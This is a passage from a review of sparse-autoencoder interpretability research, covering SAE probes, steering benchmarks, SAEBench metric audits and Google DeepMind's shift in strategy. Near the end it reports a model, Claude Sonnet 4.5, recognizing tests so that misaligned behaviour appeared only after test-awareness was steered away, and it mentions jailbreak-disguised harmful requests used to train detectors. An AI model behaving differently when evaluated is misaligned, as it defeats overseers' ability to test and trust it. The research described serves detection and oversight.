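One of the shifted tasks shows how an SAE probe can fail. The task is to recognize sentences that contain the phrase "living room", and one latent does this with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 on French translations. Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent fired most strongly on the English version and not at all on the French one. The latent represents something narrower than its description, "mentions of living rooms". They also removed latents that another language model judged irrelevant to the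 task. This raised the AUROC by 0.024 on the living-room task and 0.052 on another, much less than the shift had lowered it.

### When a weak baseline makes SAEs look good

Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes. They took each latent's highest value over all tokens in a text, so their probes could use information from anywhere in it. For the ordinary probe, they took the highest value of each raw coordinate, which summarizes activations poorly because single coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning.

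Kantamneni and colleagues built a stronger alternative that learns two vectors, $q$ and $v$. The first decides how much weight each token gets, and the second scores the token's activation for the concept:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t \operatorname{softmax}_t(x_t \cdot q)\,(x_t \cdot v)$$

They compared the share of datasets on which SAE probes won:

| SAE probe | Ordinary methods | SAE wins |
|---|---|---|
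| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Highest value over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two | Better of last token and learned weights | 8.7% |

Using the whole text helped both SAEs and ordinary probes. Someone who stopped at the middle row would have credited the SAE with a benefit that came largely from using more tokens. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes this as a pattern in which early results for SAEs looked promising, but the advantage disappeared once the team looked hard for a strong baseline.

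Other studies have reported better results for SAE classifiers. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, cautions against attributing the whole disagreement to how each study combined tokens. The studies also differ in their models, latents, classifiers and baselines, so SAE classifiers can have positive results on some tasks but offer little benefit for probing in general.

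Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAE latents to find faults in datasets, and simpler methods found many of the same faults. One latent fired on ungrammatical sentences, including many that a well-known grammar dataset labels as correct. A vote among three language models put the share of wrong labels at 25%. Logistic regression had flagged many of the same sentences. In a dataset of human and AI writing, a latent that fires on punctuation revealed that the AI texts usually end in a period and the human ones in a space. An ordinary probe showed this too, once the researchers ran it over 2.8 million tokens of general text and looked at where it responded most. Using the SAE was more convenient because Neuronpedia already describes the latents, and an SAE can separate patterns that a single probe would mix together.

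Kantamneni and colleagues also tested SAEs of eight designs that Karvonen and colleagues had trained for SAEBench. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues looked more closely at the practical problem of detecting harmful user requests. They used the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B and 4,046 training examples, with harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, text designed to get a model to comply anyway. They also made some harmful-looking prompts innocent, for example by asking only how many words the request contains.

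The main test used 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks and innocent rewordings that didn't appear in training. The team expected SAE probes to do better here, because a probe that uses only a few concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new data. The best single latent couldn't fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fit the training data and did well on similar examples but, contrary to the team's prediction, were clearly worse on the new datasets and jailbreaks.

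Smith and colleagues then tested whether the SAEs' training data explained their worse performance. Gemma Scope's SAEs had been trained on general text, not conversations, so the team trained them further on chat data. This closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

Another experiment helps explain why. The team trained a linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction of each activation, with no limit on the number of latents. On examples like the training data, this probe did almost as well as one trained on the original activations. On the new data, it was worse by 0.048 with the original SAEs and by 0.039 with the further-trained ones. The SAEs had therefore lost some of the information that helps a probe generalize, so the limit on latents can't be the whole explanation.

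SAEs did help the team find a flaw in the training data. In an early version, only the harmless requests included questions, and the team noticed because an SAE latent for question marks separated the two classes so well. They fixed this and other differences between the classes before running the comparison. The linear probe also benefited from the cleaner data, so the final scores somewhat understate what the SAEs contributed.

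### What losing at probing implies

Sam Marks, who helped develop the SHIFT procedure behind SAEBench's spurious correlation score, objected to the conclusion. He argued that even an SAE that perfectly split activations into understandable concepts might not give better sparse probes. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few concepts, which isn't really a claim about SAEs.

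Neel Nanda, who worked on both the DeepMind study and the 113-dataset study, replied that he would have accepted SAEs coming a close second. A large gap suggests either that harmful intent isn't one of the model's own concepts or that the SAEs failed to find it. Smith and colleagues concede much of Marks's point, writing that they are no longer sure an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on new kinds of data. I think Marks's objection applies to the results for single latents and small sets of latents. It doesn't apply to the reconstruction test, where the probe could use everything the SAE had kept.

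Marks proposed a test he considers fairer, based on cases where a researcher knows that a classifier relies on the wrong cue but has no examples where the cue predicts the wrong answer. An ordinary probe can't be trained to distinguish the cue from the right answer in these cases, but SHIFT can still work because a person chooses which latents to delete. Marks adds that deleting gendered words later turned out to work well on SHIFT's task of removing gender from a profession classifier, so the task was easier than he had thought.

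The team's results, along with similar ones from other groups, led it to give SAE research a lower priority.

### Better latents for steering

The replies on steering have more experimental support. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, who also worked on MIB or its competition, argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) that AxBench used the wrong latents. They distinguish input features, which respond to particular words in the text, from output features, which make the model produce particular words.

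To tell them apart, they first multiply a latent's decoder direction by the model's output matrix, which gives the 20 tokens that the latent should promote most. They then amplify the latent while the model reads the neutral phrase "In my experience," and see which of those tokens ranks highest as the next word. If $r$ is its rank, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary, they compute

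$$P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p$$

The output score is $P$ with the latent amplified minus $P$ without amplification. If amplifying a latent turns "hair" from an unlikely next word into the most likely one, with a probability of 0.8, the latent scores about 0.8.

Few latents have both a high input score and a high output score. One latent in Gemma-2 fires on the word "primary" but has an output score near zero. Amplifying it does nothing at first and then makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A later-layer latent for hair has an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produces a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Input features are most common in early layers and output features in late ones, which helps explain why AxBench's best detectors were often poor at steering.

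Arad and colleagues then repeated AxBench's steering test on Gemma-2-9B, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, selected latents | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

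Selection clearly helps, but by less than the table suggests. At layer 31, repeating the test raised the score from 0.140 to 0.387, which is most of the total gain. Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable language-model judge could explain the increase. They didn't rerun the other methods, whose scores might have risen too. Selection also removes concepts from the test, because each concept is paired with one latent. The SAE's average therefore covers only the concepts with suitable latents, while the other methods' averages cover all 500.

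In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the labels instead. They ran Gemma-2-9B on posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they measured how often it fired in each post and looked for a tag that matched this pattern. They kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs that passed a low threshold for the output score.

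With labels from several of the forums, SAE steering scored about as well as AxBench's published result for LoRA, but below prompting. On the concept score alone, the gap to prompting mostly closed. Most of this improvement seems to come from the labels, since dropping the output score made only a modest difference. But Jørgensen and Hansen used their own concepts, and prompting also scored higher on these than on AxBench's. Popular forum topics may be easier to work into an answer than Neuronpedia's labels. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that the judge gave no concept points to some answers that clearly contained the concept, so small differences between AxBench scores may mean little.

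Choosing which latents to steer with is still an open problem. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the latents most strongly correlated with a behavior are often not the best ones for steering toward it. Latents that point in a similar direction to a probe for the behavior can work about as well, so it helps to include several latents that each capture part of the same concept. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) try to predict how strongly a latent must be steered from the decoder's geometry alone. The crowding of other latents' directions around it partly predicts this, with rank correlations of up to 0.55 in magnitude, but the relationship weakens in late layers.

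Prompting's lead on AxBench is also less certain now because of a method that doesn't use SAEs. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) compared a model's activations with and without a steering prompt, and found that the prompt changes them strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Most steering methods add the same vector at every token. Their method instead learns one direction and a small function that sets how much of it to add based on each token's activation. They trained it to imitate successful prompts and report that it compares favorably with prompting on AxBench. Steering through activations can therefore compete with prompting, but so far the best results come from directions that researchers trained for the concept being steered.

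### Finding concepts nobody specified

All three tests start from a concept that the researcher can already name. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that SAEs are the wrong tool for this task. Someone who can name a concept can usually collect examples and train a probe, or ask for the concept in a prompt. SAEs are at a disadvantage to probes because an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, and to prompting because language models are trained to follow instructions. But an SAE can provide a long list of candidate concepts that nobody had to write down first.

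Their main example is a study of what makes people click on news headlines. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the latents that best predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, for example that headlines about a certain theme get more clicks. This method produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, using topic models or counting short phrases, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

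In another example, Anthropic researchers used a close relative of SAEs to study how a model writes rhyming couplets. After the model finished a line ending in "grab it", but before it started the next line, a feature was active for "rabbit", the word that ends the next line. The researchers intervened on the model and confirmed that it was planning its rhyme. Few people would have thought to train a probe for "rabbit" at that point.

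Peng and colleagues also explain why faulty latents do less harm when researchers use them only to suggest hypotheses. A latent that misses 5% of the relevant headlines makes a worse detector, but researchers can label the headlines directly and test the hypothesis on those labels, without the latent.

The argument fits the pattern of results well, including the question-mark latent that Smith and colleagues found useful, but outside baselines are still needed. Ordinary probes also exposed the faults in the grammar and AI-writing datasets, and Marks reports that plain semantic search was a good alternative to SAEs in an exercise where teams had to find out what was wrong with a model. The headline study is stronger evidence because it compared the SAE with other ways of generating hypotheses. Movva led that study and co-wrote the position paper, so comparisons by other groups would make the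 case more convincing.

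## Do SAEBench's scores track real quality?

Researchers can check SAEBench's scores only indirectly, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features. An SAE with random parts should score badly, and the same SAE should get nearly the same score every time it is tested. On artificial data, where researchers know the features, SAEs that find more of them should score higher. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) fail several of these checks, and the probing test with 113 datasets does best. The Matryoshka SAE's lead on absorption holds up, but its other leads are less certain than they first seemed.

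### SAEs with random parts

An SAE's encoder determines when each latent fires, and its decoder determines what the latent adds to the reconstruction. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary SAEs with three kinds of control:

- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder directions keep their random starting values, while the encoder learns as usual.
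- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction has to stay at 0.8 or above. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.)
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder directions stay random, and training sets only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

If the scores reflect learned features, fully trained SAEs should beat these controls easily. The table shows averages over three training runs for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

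| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

On automated interpretability, the fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. Half of the passages in this test activate the latent, so guessing would score 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the controls match trained SAEs and that current scores aren't enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

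However, their main comparison uses the best control for each score, and no single control comes close to full training on every score. The frozen decoder comes close on single-latent probing, but its RAVEL score is only a little above the 0.5 that an SAE would get by changing nothing. The soft-frozen decoder matches full training on RAVEL but scores 13 points lower on probing with five latents. The frozen encoder's single-latent score is about the same as the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues measured for one raw coordinate. In 30 comparisons across three layers and two models, full training was significantly better in 21 on single-latent probing and in 20 on RAVEL.

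The RAVEL results at the other two layers add little. Every SAE there, trained or not, scored between 0.48 and 0.54, so the controls matched a trained SAE that could barely edit a fact.

The controls also learn more than their names suggest. Sparse probing and automated interpretability use only the encoder, which is free to learn in both decoder controls. The soft-frozen decoder can learn somewhat too. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to any perpendicular direction, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, whereas two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that these decoder directions have practically no chance of coinciding with a given true feature, but partial alignment may be enough to change "France" to "Japan". When they raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which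 reduces the possible cosine to a perpendicular direction to 0.31, the RAVEL score fell to 0.68.

The experiment shows that a score such as 0.72 means little without a control. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three controls alongside any new design and reporting the gap between the design and the controls on each score. They didn't test SCR, TPP or absorption.

### A random model and a fully random SAE

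Karvonen and colleagues had already tried a different control, in which the language model was random and the SAE was trained normally. They trained TopK SAEs with about 16,000 latents on layer 10 of Pythia-1B, and others on a copy of the model with its random starting weights. The copy has not been trained on any text, but its activations still depend on the input, so probes can extract some information from them. In the sparse probing tasks, a probe on all the coordinates was 94% accurate with the trained model and 84% accurate with the random one.

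SAEs from the trained model did much better on sparse probing and SCR, and slightly better on automated interpretability, but SAEs from the random model scored higher on TPP. Karvonen and colleagues consider TPP comparisons between models misleading, because TPP measures how far a probe's accuracy falls when latents are removed, and probes on the random model start from a lower accuracy. They therefore caution against treating the result as a fault in the metric.

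That is a fair reason not to compare the two scores, but it doesn't explain why the random model's is higher. A probe that starts at 84% accuracy can fall only 34 points before it reaches chance, and one that starts at 94% can fall 44, so a lower start should limit TPP. Probes on the random model may rely on a few highly predictive words, which would make them easy to disrupt selectively, but Karvonen and colleagues didn't test this.

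Chanin later randomized the SAE itself. He took a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents and made two damaged versions. In one, he shuffled the decoder, so that each latent fired on the right text but added some other latent's direction. In the other, he replaced all the weights with random ones and set the threshold to keep L0 the same. These scores come from a reduced version of some of the tests:

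| Score | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Probing on 113 datasets, five latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The fully random SAE does clearly worse on all six scores, so none of them is meaningless. But shuffling the decoder has no effect on the three probing and interpretability scores, so an SAE could do well on them even if its latents' decoder directions were useless for steering or editing.

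The random SAE's scores in the table also serve as baselines. On five-latent probing, the random SAE gets 0.74, so the original's 0.86 is only 0.12 above the baseline. On automated interpretability, the random SAE's 0.69 is close to the 0.71 that a judge gets by always predicting that the latent won't fire.

### Artificial activations with known features

These controls show whether a score can detect a very bad SAE. To find out whether it can rank reasonable ones, researchers need to know how good each SAE really is. *SynthSAEBench*, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, makes this possible by replacing the language model with a program that generates activations:

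$$a = b + \sum_i c_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $c_i$ is its strength (zero when it's inactive) and $b$ is a constant vector. There are 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and about 34 of them are active at once. The program copies several properties that researchers expect in real models:

- **Unequal frequency.** The most common features are active in up to 40% of activations and the rarest in about 0.05%.
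- **Hierarchy.** Two-thirds of the features belong to 128 trees. A child can be active only with its parent, as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and no two children of the same parent are active together.
- **Correlation.** Some features tend to occur together.
- **Overlap.** The directions interfere with each other about as much as a billion features would in a model of Gemma-2-2B's width, by the paper's estimate.

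Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents because they assume real SAEs also have fewer latents than the model has features. Training one takes 15 to 20 minutes on a high-end graphics card, so it's practical to repeat each run with five random seeds.

They score the results in two ways. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) tests the decoder. The software pairs each latent with a different true feature, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity, and averages the absolute cosine:

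$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{4096} \sum_{(i,j)} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

where $w_j$ is the direction of the latent paired with feature $i$. The F1 score tests when the latents fire. Suppose a feature is active in 100 activations, and the matching latent fires on 90 of those and on 30 others. It finds 90% of the cases (its recall), and 75% of its firings are correct (its precision). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, or about 0.82.

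### Which designs found the features

Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 despite poor reconstruction. BatchTopK and JumpReLU scored similarly on all three measures. Matching Pursuit, which picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next, had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found out why by changing the number of dimensions. With fewer dimensions, the features overlapped more, and most designs reconstructed the activations less well. Matching Pursuit reconstructed them better, but its MCC and F1 fell. It was using chance overlaps between directions to reduce the error without finding the features. On a real model, a researcher would see only the improvement in reconstruction.

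The Matryoshka SAE kept its lead under most changes to the data, including weaker or stronger correlations and deeper trees. The main exception was when each feature's strength varied a lot, where the basic ReLU design had the best MCC. But all of these variants kept the hierarchy, which suits Matryoshka training. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also modified the training term that revives inactive latents so that it applied to each nested dictionary, and the Matryoshka SAE did better with this version than with the standard one.

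Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on synthetic data without a hierarchy. The data had 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and each SAE had exactly 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 and TopK recovered 99.9%, where recovery means a cosine similarity above 0.8. With more realistic frequencies, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs 7 to 9%, almost all of them common features. Matryoshka had no clear advantage over BatchTopK, as one would expect if its lead depends on hierarchy.

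But hierarchy can't be the full explanation, because Korznikov and colleagues also ran their SAEs on SynthSAEBench and got a different order. At an L0 of 20, the average similarity between true and learned features was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. They used their own training settings and a different measure of recovery, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hadn't included plain TopK. The synthetic ranking evidently depends on such choices. TopK's success didn't carry over to real activations, where its frozen controls again came close to the trained SAE.

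### How much the scores vary

In May 2026, David Chanin published an audit of six SAEBench evaluations. He co-wrote SAEBench, built its absorption metric with a colleague, and is the first author of SynthSAEBench.

He first ran each evaluation five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed. The seed affects, among other things, which examples the software samples and how it trains its probes. SAEBench was designed to give the same result every time, but fixing the seed only hides this variation.

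Chanin then worked out how far apart two SAEs have to be, with one run each, before the difference is statistically reliable at the 95% level. If one run has a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. Because he estimated $s$ from only five runs, the usual multiplier of 1.96 rises to 2.78:

$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

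| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

If one SAE scores 0.72 on single-latent probing and another scores 0.74, the difference may be due to chance. TPP scores are much noisier relative to their size. For the smaller Gemma Scope SAE, TPP with 10 latents averages 0.037 with a standard deviation of 0.015, which gives a threshold of 0.059 for telling two single runs apart. A random SAE scores about zero, so a single run of each might not distinguish the two.

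The overall RAVEL score varies less than the cause and isolation scores it averages. Those scores each have a standard deviation of nearly 0.02, but they tend to move in opposite directions. A mask that swaps more latents changes the target fact more often but also disturbs other facts more often, so the average hardly changes.

The thresholds are a rough guide, since noise varies by up to about a factor of two between SAEs. They are too strict for SAEBench's main claims, which rest on curves through several SAEs of each design. They are too lenient in another respect, because they account only for variation between repeated tests of one SAE, and training the same design again can change its score by much more.

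### Scores that fall during training

Chanin next tested SAEs at different stages of training, assuming that a good metric should improve during training. He trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at L0s of 50 and 100 for 1.5 billion tokens each, three times as long as SAEBench's own SAEs, and tested them at 28 points along the way.

Most scores rose with more training tokens. TPP rose for all four SAEs with up to 10 latents removed, but fell for all four with 50 or more removed. SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs at every number of latents removed. With 10 removed, it fell by 0.065 per billion tokens for one and 0.033 for the other.

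A falling score may not be as clear a sign of a bad metric as Chanin suggests. Longer training could make an SAE reconstruct better while splitting or absorbing more of its general concepts, which should lower SCR. With few latents removed, SCR rose or stayed nearly flat for the Matryoshka SAE with an L0 of 50, which would fit this explanation. Measuring absorption at the same checkpoints would test this, but the audit left absorption out.

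The four SAEs were deliberately very different. Researchers more often want to compare small changes to one design, so Chanin also trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, each from three different seeds. The variants differed only in how many nested dictionary sizes, from one to four, the software drew at each training step. For each of 34 scores, he measured what share of the variation came from the choice of variant rather than the seed or checkpoint.

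By this measure, only seven scores clearly separated the variants. Four are basic metrics such as squared error and the share of latents that ever fire. The others are RAVEL and the 113-dataset probing test, run with one latent and with five. In the original single-latent probing test, the variant accounted for 5% of the variation in scores and the training seed for 71%. For nine scores, including SCR with 10 latents, a different variant scored best with each of the three seeds, though random rankings would produce that result 38% of the time.

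This shows that a single training run can't settle a small design question. The other 27 scores may still be right, because the four variants may be about equally good at what those scores measure. Squared error can rank the variants consistently because it has little noise, but it measures reconstruction, and doubts about reconstruction as a guide to quality led to SAEBench.

Different scores also gave nearly unrelated rankings of the four variants. The average rank correlation was 0.08, where 1 means two rankings agree completely, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one reverses the other. For the four very different SAEs, the average was 0.44.

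### Do better SAEs score higher?

The most direct part of the audit uses SynthSAEBench. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on its artificial activations, using five designs at seven L0s, and built synthetic versions of three SAEBench tests. A probing task, for instance, might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is active, or whether at least one of two features is. Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real text, so he couldn't include them.

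The table shows the rank correlation between each score and MCC. The three columns use 1, 4 and 16 latents for probing, and 10, 100 and 500 for the other tests.

| Score | Fewest latents | Middle | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, single features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Probing, combinations of features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

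Probing scores track MCC fairly well, but they stop distinguishing SAEs once most are above 99% accuracy. With 10 latents, TPP is unrelated to MCC and negatively correlated with F1 (−0.69). TPP also correlates better with MCC when the test uses rare features that the SAEs are too small to represent, which suggests it measures something other than how well an SAE captures a concept.

SCR appears to track quality fairly well when it removes 10 latents. But Chanin also tested a perfect dictionary, whose latents had exactly the right directions and strengths for the 4,096 most common features, and 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher. This is probably because SCR removes a fixed number of latents. If a perfect dictionary stores the unwanted concept in one latent, removing 10 deletes nine that have little to do with it. An SAE that spreads the concept over 10 latents loses less of everything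 else. This would also explain why the correlation becomes negative as the number of removed latents grows, since the best SAEs would lose the most unrelated latents. Chanin didn't test this explanation, but if it's right, letting the number vary might fix the metric.

Chanin also reports that SCR's correlation with MCC ranges from 0.90 to −0.10 when he changes how often features are active or how much their strengths vary. This is weaker evidence than it looks because each variant had only five trained SAEs, and correlations between unrelated rankings of five items vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. Probing's correlation with MCC also ranged from 0.00 to 1.00 in these tests, and Chanin attributes the zero to how MCC changes with L0 in that dataset.

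He concludes that researchers should stop using SCR and TPP to evaluate SAEs. The case against TPP is strong, as is the case against SCR when 50 or more latents are removed. But SAEBench's main results come from removing 20 latents, where SCR still correlates positively with MCC. When few latents were removed, SCR also separated the four very different SAEs better than RAVEL did.

The audit has other limits:

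- The training experiments use only Gemma-2-2B, and the four very different SAEs had one training run each.
- The 35 synthetic SAEs differ in L0 as well as design. MCC tends to rise or stay level as L0 increases, so a score that simply rises with L0 would correlate with it too.
- The synthetic features are straight directions by construction. Real models may represent some concepts differently, so a metric that passes here could still fail on a language model.
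- Chanin left out absorption because it diagnoses one specific fault, and unlearning because it needs a chat model.

### Do two training runs find the same features?

If SAE latents were the model's own features, training the same SAE twice with different seeds should produce much the same dictionary. Chanin cites a 2025 study by Paulo and Belrose in which only about 30% of the features were shared between such runs.

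Two runs could have low overlap even if their latents aren't arbitrary. If a model has far more features than the SAE has latents, each run could find a different subset of the real features. The runs could also find the same concepts but split them into latents differently. Still, the low overlap rules out treating one dictionary as the definitive list of the model's concepts.

Korznikov and colleagues offer a hypothesis that could explain the differences. After 5% of training, one JumpReLU SAE already had a variance explained of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, but most of its decoder directions had barely moved from their random starting points. If much of the reconstruction comes from small adjustments to a random dictionary, different starting points would produce different dictionaries. Their measurements cover only the first 10% of training.

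None of SAEBench's eight metrics measures consistency between training runs, so two SAEs with little in common can have identical scores. Song and colleagues propose a score that matches latents between runs, similar to MCC but with a second SAE in place of the known features. It would be a useful addition, but high consistency isn't enough on its own, because an SAE whose decoder was frozen at the same random directions in every run would be perfectly consistent even though those directions were never trained.

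### Is the absorption metric sound?

SAEBench tests absorption only on the first letters of words. In *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, the blogger kubadvorak tests it on whether a word is capitalized and compares two ways of measuring it. One follows SAEBench and measures how much other latents contribute along the probe's direction. The other follows the original 2024 method and tests whether the model uses another latent in place of the main one.

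The direction-based measure detected absorption in 12% of the tested tokens, compared with 3% for a random direction. The causal measure detected none in 727 tokens on Gemma-2-2B or 273 on Gemma-2-9B. Neither a weak model nor a test that can't detect absorption explains this result, because the larger model could do the capitalization task 91% of the time, and the causal measure detected absorption for spelling at the same layer in 4.5% of cases. kubadvorak suggests that the SAE spreads capitalization over several latents, and that one of them can look dominant on the direction-based measure even if the model doesn't rely on it.

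This is a reasonable warning against using the metric on new concepts without checking it first, but the evidence is a small effect for one property, reported in a personal blog post. The 95% confidence intervals for 12% and 3% overlap slightly. The post counts a case only if a single other latent dominates, whereas SAEBench's default settings count contributions from any number of latents, so the post's results don't apply directly to SAEBench. For first letters, both measures detect absorption, but in different amounts.

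### What remains of the Matryoshka advantage

Karvonen and colleagues reported that Matryoshka SAEs led on five metrics. Without SCR and TPP, three are left: absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing.

The lead on sparse probing is weak evidence of better quality. All the designs score within a narrow range on that test, scores from two single runs have to differ by 0.035 to be distinguishable, and retraining adds more variation. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried SAEBench's SAEs on their 113 datasets, newer designs had only a slight, statistically insignificant advantage.

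The RAVEL result is better supported. RAVEL scores vary little when the same SAE is retested, and RAVEL is one of the few metrics that separated similar Matryoshka variants. But it's unclear how much the score changes when an SAE is retrained. Over three training runs of a BatchTopK SAE, Korznikov and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.049 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the layer that SAEBench mainly uses. At layer 19 it was only 0.011, but every SAE there scored close to 0.5. If the larger figure is typical, a modest lead in SAEBench could be due to chance, because SAEBench has only one training run at each setting. An SAE with a soft-frozen decoder can also match a fully trained one on RAVEL, so a high score shows that an SAE is useful for editing facts but doesn't show that it has found the model's own features.

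Absorption remains the best evidence for the Matryoshka design. Bussmann and colleagues measured a gap between Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs that is far larger than the 9 points in dispute for capitalization. The gap also has a known mechanism and isn't limited to Gemma-2-2B. It's less certain how far the gap extends beyond spelling, because researchers have mostly measured absorption on letters.

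The synthetic results further support Matryoshka SAEs when concepts form hierarchies, such as "Lily" falling under female words, but not when features are independent. Even with hierarchies, this support is conditional, because Korznikov and colleagues got the opposite ranking on the same benchmark. Someone who wants a general latent to fire on all its special cases still has good reason to choose a Matryoshka SAE. The claim that Matryoshka SAEs separate unrelated concepts better now rests mainly on RAVEL, with weaker support from SCR at 20 latents.

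## Did common tests change which methods researchers use?

Shared benchmarks changed how methods ranked. SAEBench put Matryoshka SAEs ahead of designs with better reconstruction, AxBench put prompting ahead of SAEs, and MIB found SAE latents no better than neurons. These results did not necessarily change which methods researchers used. The best evidence of whether they did is what researchers did next and the reasons they gave. Those reasons are imperfect evidence, because people can cite a result that supports a decision they had already made, or leave out one that influenced them.

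The spread of Matryoshka training, including its use in Gemma Scope 2, is fairly good evidence that SAEBench influenced which SAE designs researchers chose. It is harder to show that the suites led anyone to stop using SAEs.

### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority in March 2025, after its experiments on detecting harmful requests. On December 1, Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and six colleagues set out a broader strategy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team now works on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, measures its progress with proxy tasks, and no longer aims to reverse-engineer neural networks completely.

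A proxy task is an objective test on today's models that tracks progress toward a larger goal. Suppose the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when someone is testing them. The proxy task could be to suppress this behavior in a current model that shows it. The team asks whether success at the task would convince researchers that they had made progress toward the goal.

In the team's view, reconstruction at a given sparsity fails this test. Perfect reconstruction would be very useful, but nobody expects it, and it's unclear what an improvement from one imperfect score to another means. Nanda and colleagues write that they spent much of 2024 on SAEs and would have progressed much faster if they had measured success with proxy tasks. They cite three disappointing results:

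- **Probing.** The team's SAE probes hadn't generalized as well as it predicted. A footnote mentions a study in which SAEs made better classifiers for personal information, though they lost on English-only data.
- **Unlearning.** SAEs did similarly poorly here.
- **Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5.** Anthropic's tests for misaligned behavior found none in this model, because it had become good at recognizing tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, and misaligned behavior appeared about 8% of the time. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it.

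The Sonnet result surprised the DeepMind team, which would have expected SAEs to help with such an abstract concept. The result covers only one concept in one model. Nanda and colleagues also point out that the vector could have contained concepts related to misalignment and so caused some of the behavior, though they doubt it did.

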